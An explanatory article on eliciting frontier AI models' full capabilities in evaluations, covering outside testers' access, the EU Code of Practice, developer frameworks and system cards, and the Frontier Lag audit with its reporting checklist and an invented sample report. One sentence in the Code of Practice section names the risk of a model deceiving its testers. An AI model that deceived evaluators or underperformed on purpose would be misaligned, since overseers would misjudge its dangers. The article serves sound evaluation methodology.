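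Either approach requires time and access. In 2024, METR had about ten days with OpenAI's first o1 models, and small changes to its agent scaffold substantially improved their performance. Many failures still looked fixable at the end, so METR couldn't confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do. AISI's *Early lessons* asks developers for the ability to turn safeguards off, access to fine-tuning, and regular technical discussions with the people who know the model best. Without these, an outside tester may measure the effect of the safeguards instead of the model's capabilities.

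The best available elicitation methods also improve after a test. Testers can respond by testing again or by adding a safety margin to the measured score. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists new agent frameworks and newly discovered elicitation methods among the reasons to retest. METR's testers have to declare that their safety margin is large enough, and METR has outlined research that could help them calculate one. A margin based on past gains could still be too small if someone develops a new kind of method. Ideally, testers would later compare their projections with what agents achieved.

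### What the rules require

The most detailed official requirements are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool, but a developer that signs it commits to its rules on testing.

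The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the appendix that contains the rules on elicitation. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers. The methods must match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and changes to the amount of computation at test time. The appendix also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity.

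A test that uses one plain prompt would rarely satisfy these rules if attackers could easily build a better set-up. The requirement to match misusers resembles Redwood Research's condition for using a red team's result to limit risk. But "state of the art" changes over time and has no numerical threshold, so a developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether an evaluation met it. The code also builds safety margins into the levels of risk that developers may accept, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

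Developers have set similar standards in their own frameworks. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic asked whether researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could get useful results from a model. OpenAI aimed in its 2025 framework to measure what the adversary in its threat model could extract. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind instead considered the systems that people, both ordinary customers and attackers, were likely to build with the model. The companies revise these frameworks often, so an evaluation report should name the version it follows.

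### Do developers' reports support their conclusions?

Developers describe their tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 reports of eight developers with the code's requirements. It credits Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for flexible token limits in its cybersecurity tests and for results from five attempts on some tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Flexible token limits and repeated attempts both give the model more computation at test time.

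One of critics' two main complaints about these reports in 2025 was that developers didn't explain how their results supported their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed experts on most of its biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached its "high" risk level and didn't state what result would have changed that conclusion. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges without internet access, and the company still judged that its models couldn't solve enough of them to be dangerous. These conclusions may have been correct, since answering written questions is easier than building a weapon or attacking a real network. But readers couldn't check them without a stated threshold and a reason for it.

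The other complaint was poor elicitation. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, although METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. The newer model was unlikely to be half as capable, so the difference probably came mostly from the set-up. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, and later about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. The higher figure is more relevant if the user can tell which attempt is best, as they often can when a program can score the research code.

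Developers have good reason to withhold their best prompts and scaffolds for dangerous tasks, because publishing them could help attackers. This doesn't justify withholding the number of attempts, the token budget, the result that would count as dangerous, or a comparison with an outside team's score. Developers can also show the sensitive details to a regulator or outside evaluator in confidence.

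### The Frontier Lag audit

By the time an academic paper appears, the model it tested may be out of date, and the paper may not describe how it elicited the model's answers. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models on applied tasks. It measured how far each paper's best model was from the frontier, defined as the highest-scoring model available to the public at the time of that paper's tests. The scores came from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150.

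Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap to the frontier was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year while the frontier advanced by about 12.5, so the models in papers improved roughly two thirds as fast as the frontier. GPT-4o was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026, more than a year and a half after its release.

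The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. They also tried other assumptions:

| Testing date | Median gap in points |
| --- | --- |
| Assumed to be the publication date | 14.84 |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier | 10.45 |
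| Assumed to be 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 |

The last two figures are close, which suggests that many researchers may have tested fairly recent models and then taken about a year to publish. By publication, those models would have been nearly 15 points behind. If so, slow publication accounts for much of the gap readers see. But papers that state a date aren't typical. Medical papers, for example, state one much more often than coding papers do, so the figure of 3.52 may not apply to every field.

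A large gap between the tested model and the frontier doesn't show that a finding is wrong. A weakness of GPT-4o may persist in newer models, and the audit didn't rerun any experiments. Gringras and Salahshoor also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further from the frontier than papers with positive ones, but they found no significant difference. The results therefore give no general reason to dismiss papers that report failures, though a reader should still check which model failed.

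The index doesn't measure elicitation either. For each benchmark, Epoch uses a model's best score across different settings, so a paper that tested a frontier model with its reasoning turned off would show no gap. The audit's evidence on elicitation comes from what the papers disclosed. Of 524 full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on, compared with 2.2% of abstracts. More full-text papers (71.9%) disclosed their prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of papers on models that could use tools disclosed whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every setting that applied to their model.

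An estimated 52.5% of paper abstracts drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general rather than the model tested. A reader who sees that "AI" fails at diagnosis can't tell whether the test used a small model with no tools and no reasoning.

These disclosure figures have limits. The full text was available for only about a quarter of the papers. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to code all the papers and compared its coding with human coding on a small sample. The audit recorded only whether a paper described its prompting, so a clearly described bad prompt counted as disclosure. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals that found a similar pattern. In that audit, 96.9% of the papers gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

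Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how weak settings can compound. They start with a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark and apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools and reasoning, which lower the score to 9.9%. Six of the nine effects are estimates from other comparisons, and the three measured ones also involve switching to an older model, so the result can't be used to estimate how much capability a typical paper misses.

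### A checklist for reporting

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI, with 13 items:

| Item | What the paper should report |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | exact model version |
| 2 | provider and method of access |
| 3 | dates of testing |
| 4 | the model's place in its family (such as small or flagship) and why the researchers chose it |
| 5 | whether the claim is about the frontier, models in ordinary use or one tier of model |
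| 6 | any comparison group, such as doctors, and its details |
| 7 | whether reasoning was on |
| 8 | reasoning effort or budget |
| 9 | tools and retrieval |
| 10 | scaffold and number of turns |
| 11 | prompting strategy |
| 12 | sampling settings and runs per question |
| 13 | whether the conclusion matches the evidence |

Under one version of the checklist, journals would reject papers without review if they omit items 1, 5 or 7 (where it applies). Reporting these three items would take about two sentences. A separate specification of the checklist sets items 1 and 3 as the minimum, and the two versions haven't been reconciled. The testing date seems worth including in any minimum, since missing dates are the main reason the audit's estimate is so uncertain.

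The checklist has no separate item for cost, for the rule that selects an answer, or for whether the researchers tuned their prompt on the test questions. All three can change what a score means, as the results for Medprompt show. An invented report on a medical evaluation might include them like this:

> The team tested Model X, version 2026-06-15, its developer's most capable public model, through the developer's own interface on 1–3 September 2026. Reasoning was on, at the highest effort setting. The prompt, published with the results, contained a short instruction and the same five solved questions, each with its reasoning. The model had no tools or web access. It answered each question five times at temperature 1.0, with the options in a new order each time, and a program returned the most common answer, breaking ties at random. The team chose this prompt from eight candidates by testing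 each once on 1,000 MedQA training questions, then ran the chosen prompt on the 1,273 test questions, which the team had not used before. The model answered 1,209 correctly (95.0%, with a margin of error of 1.2 points). With no examples and one answer per question, it answered 1,146 correctly (90.0%). The final run cost $127 and the search for a prompt cost $160. The team read all 64 wrong replies and found no refusals or unreadable answers. MedQA is public, so the model may have seen some questions in training. The result applies to this version on exam questions, and the team did not test patient care.

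The simpler set-up left an elicitation gap of about 5 points, the difference between the two scores. Readers can judge from the cost who could afford to repeat the better result, and another team could try to beat it by starting with the published prompt.
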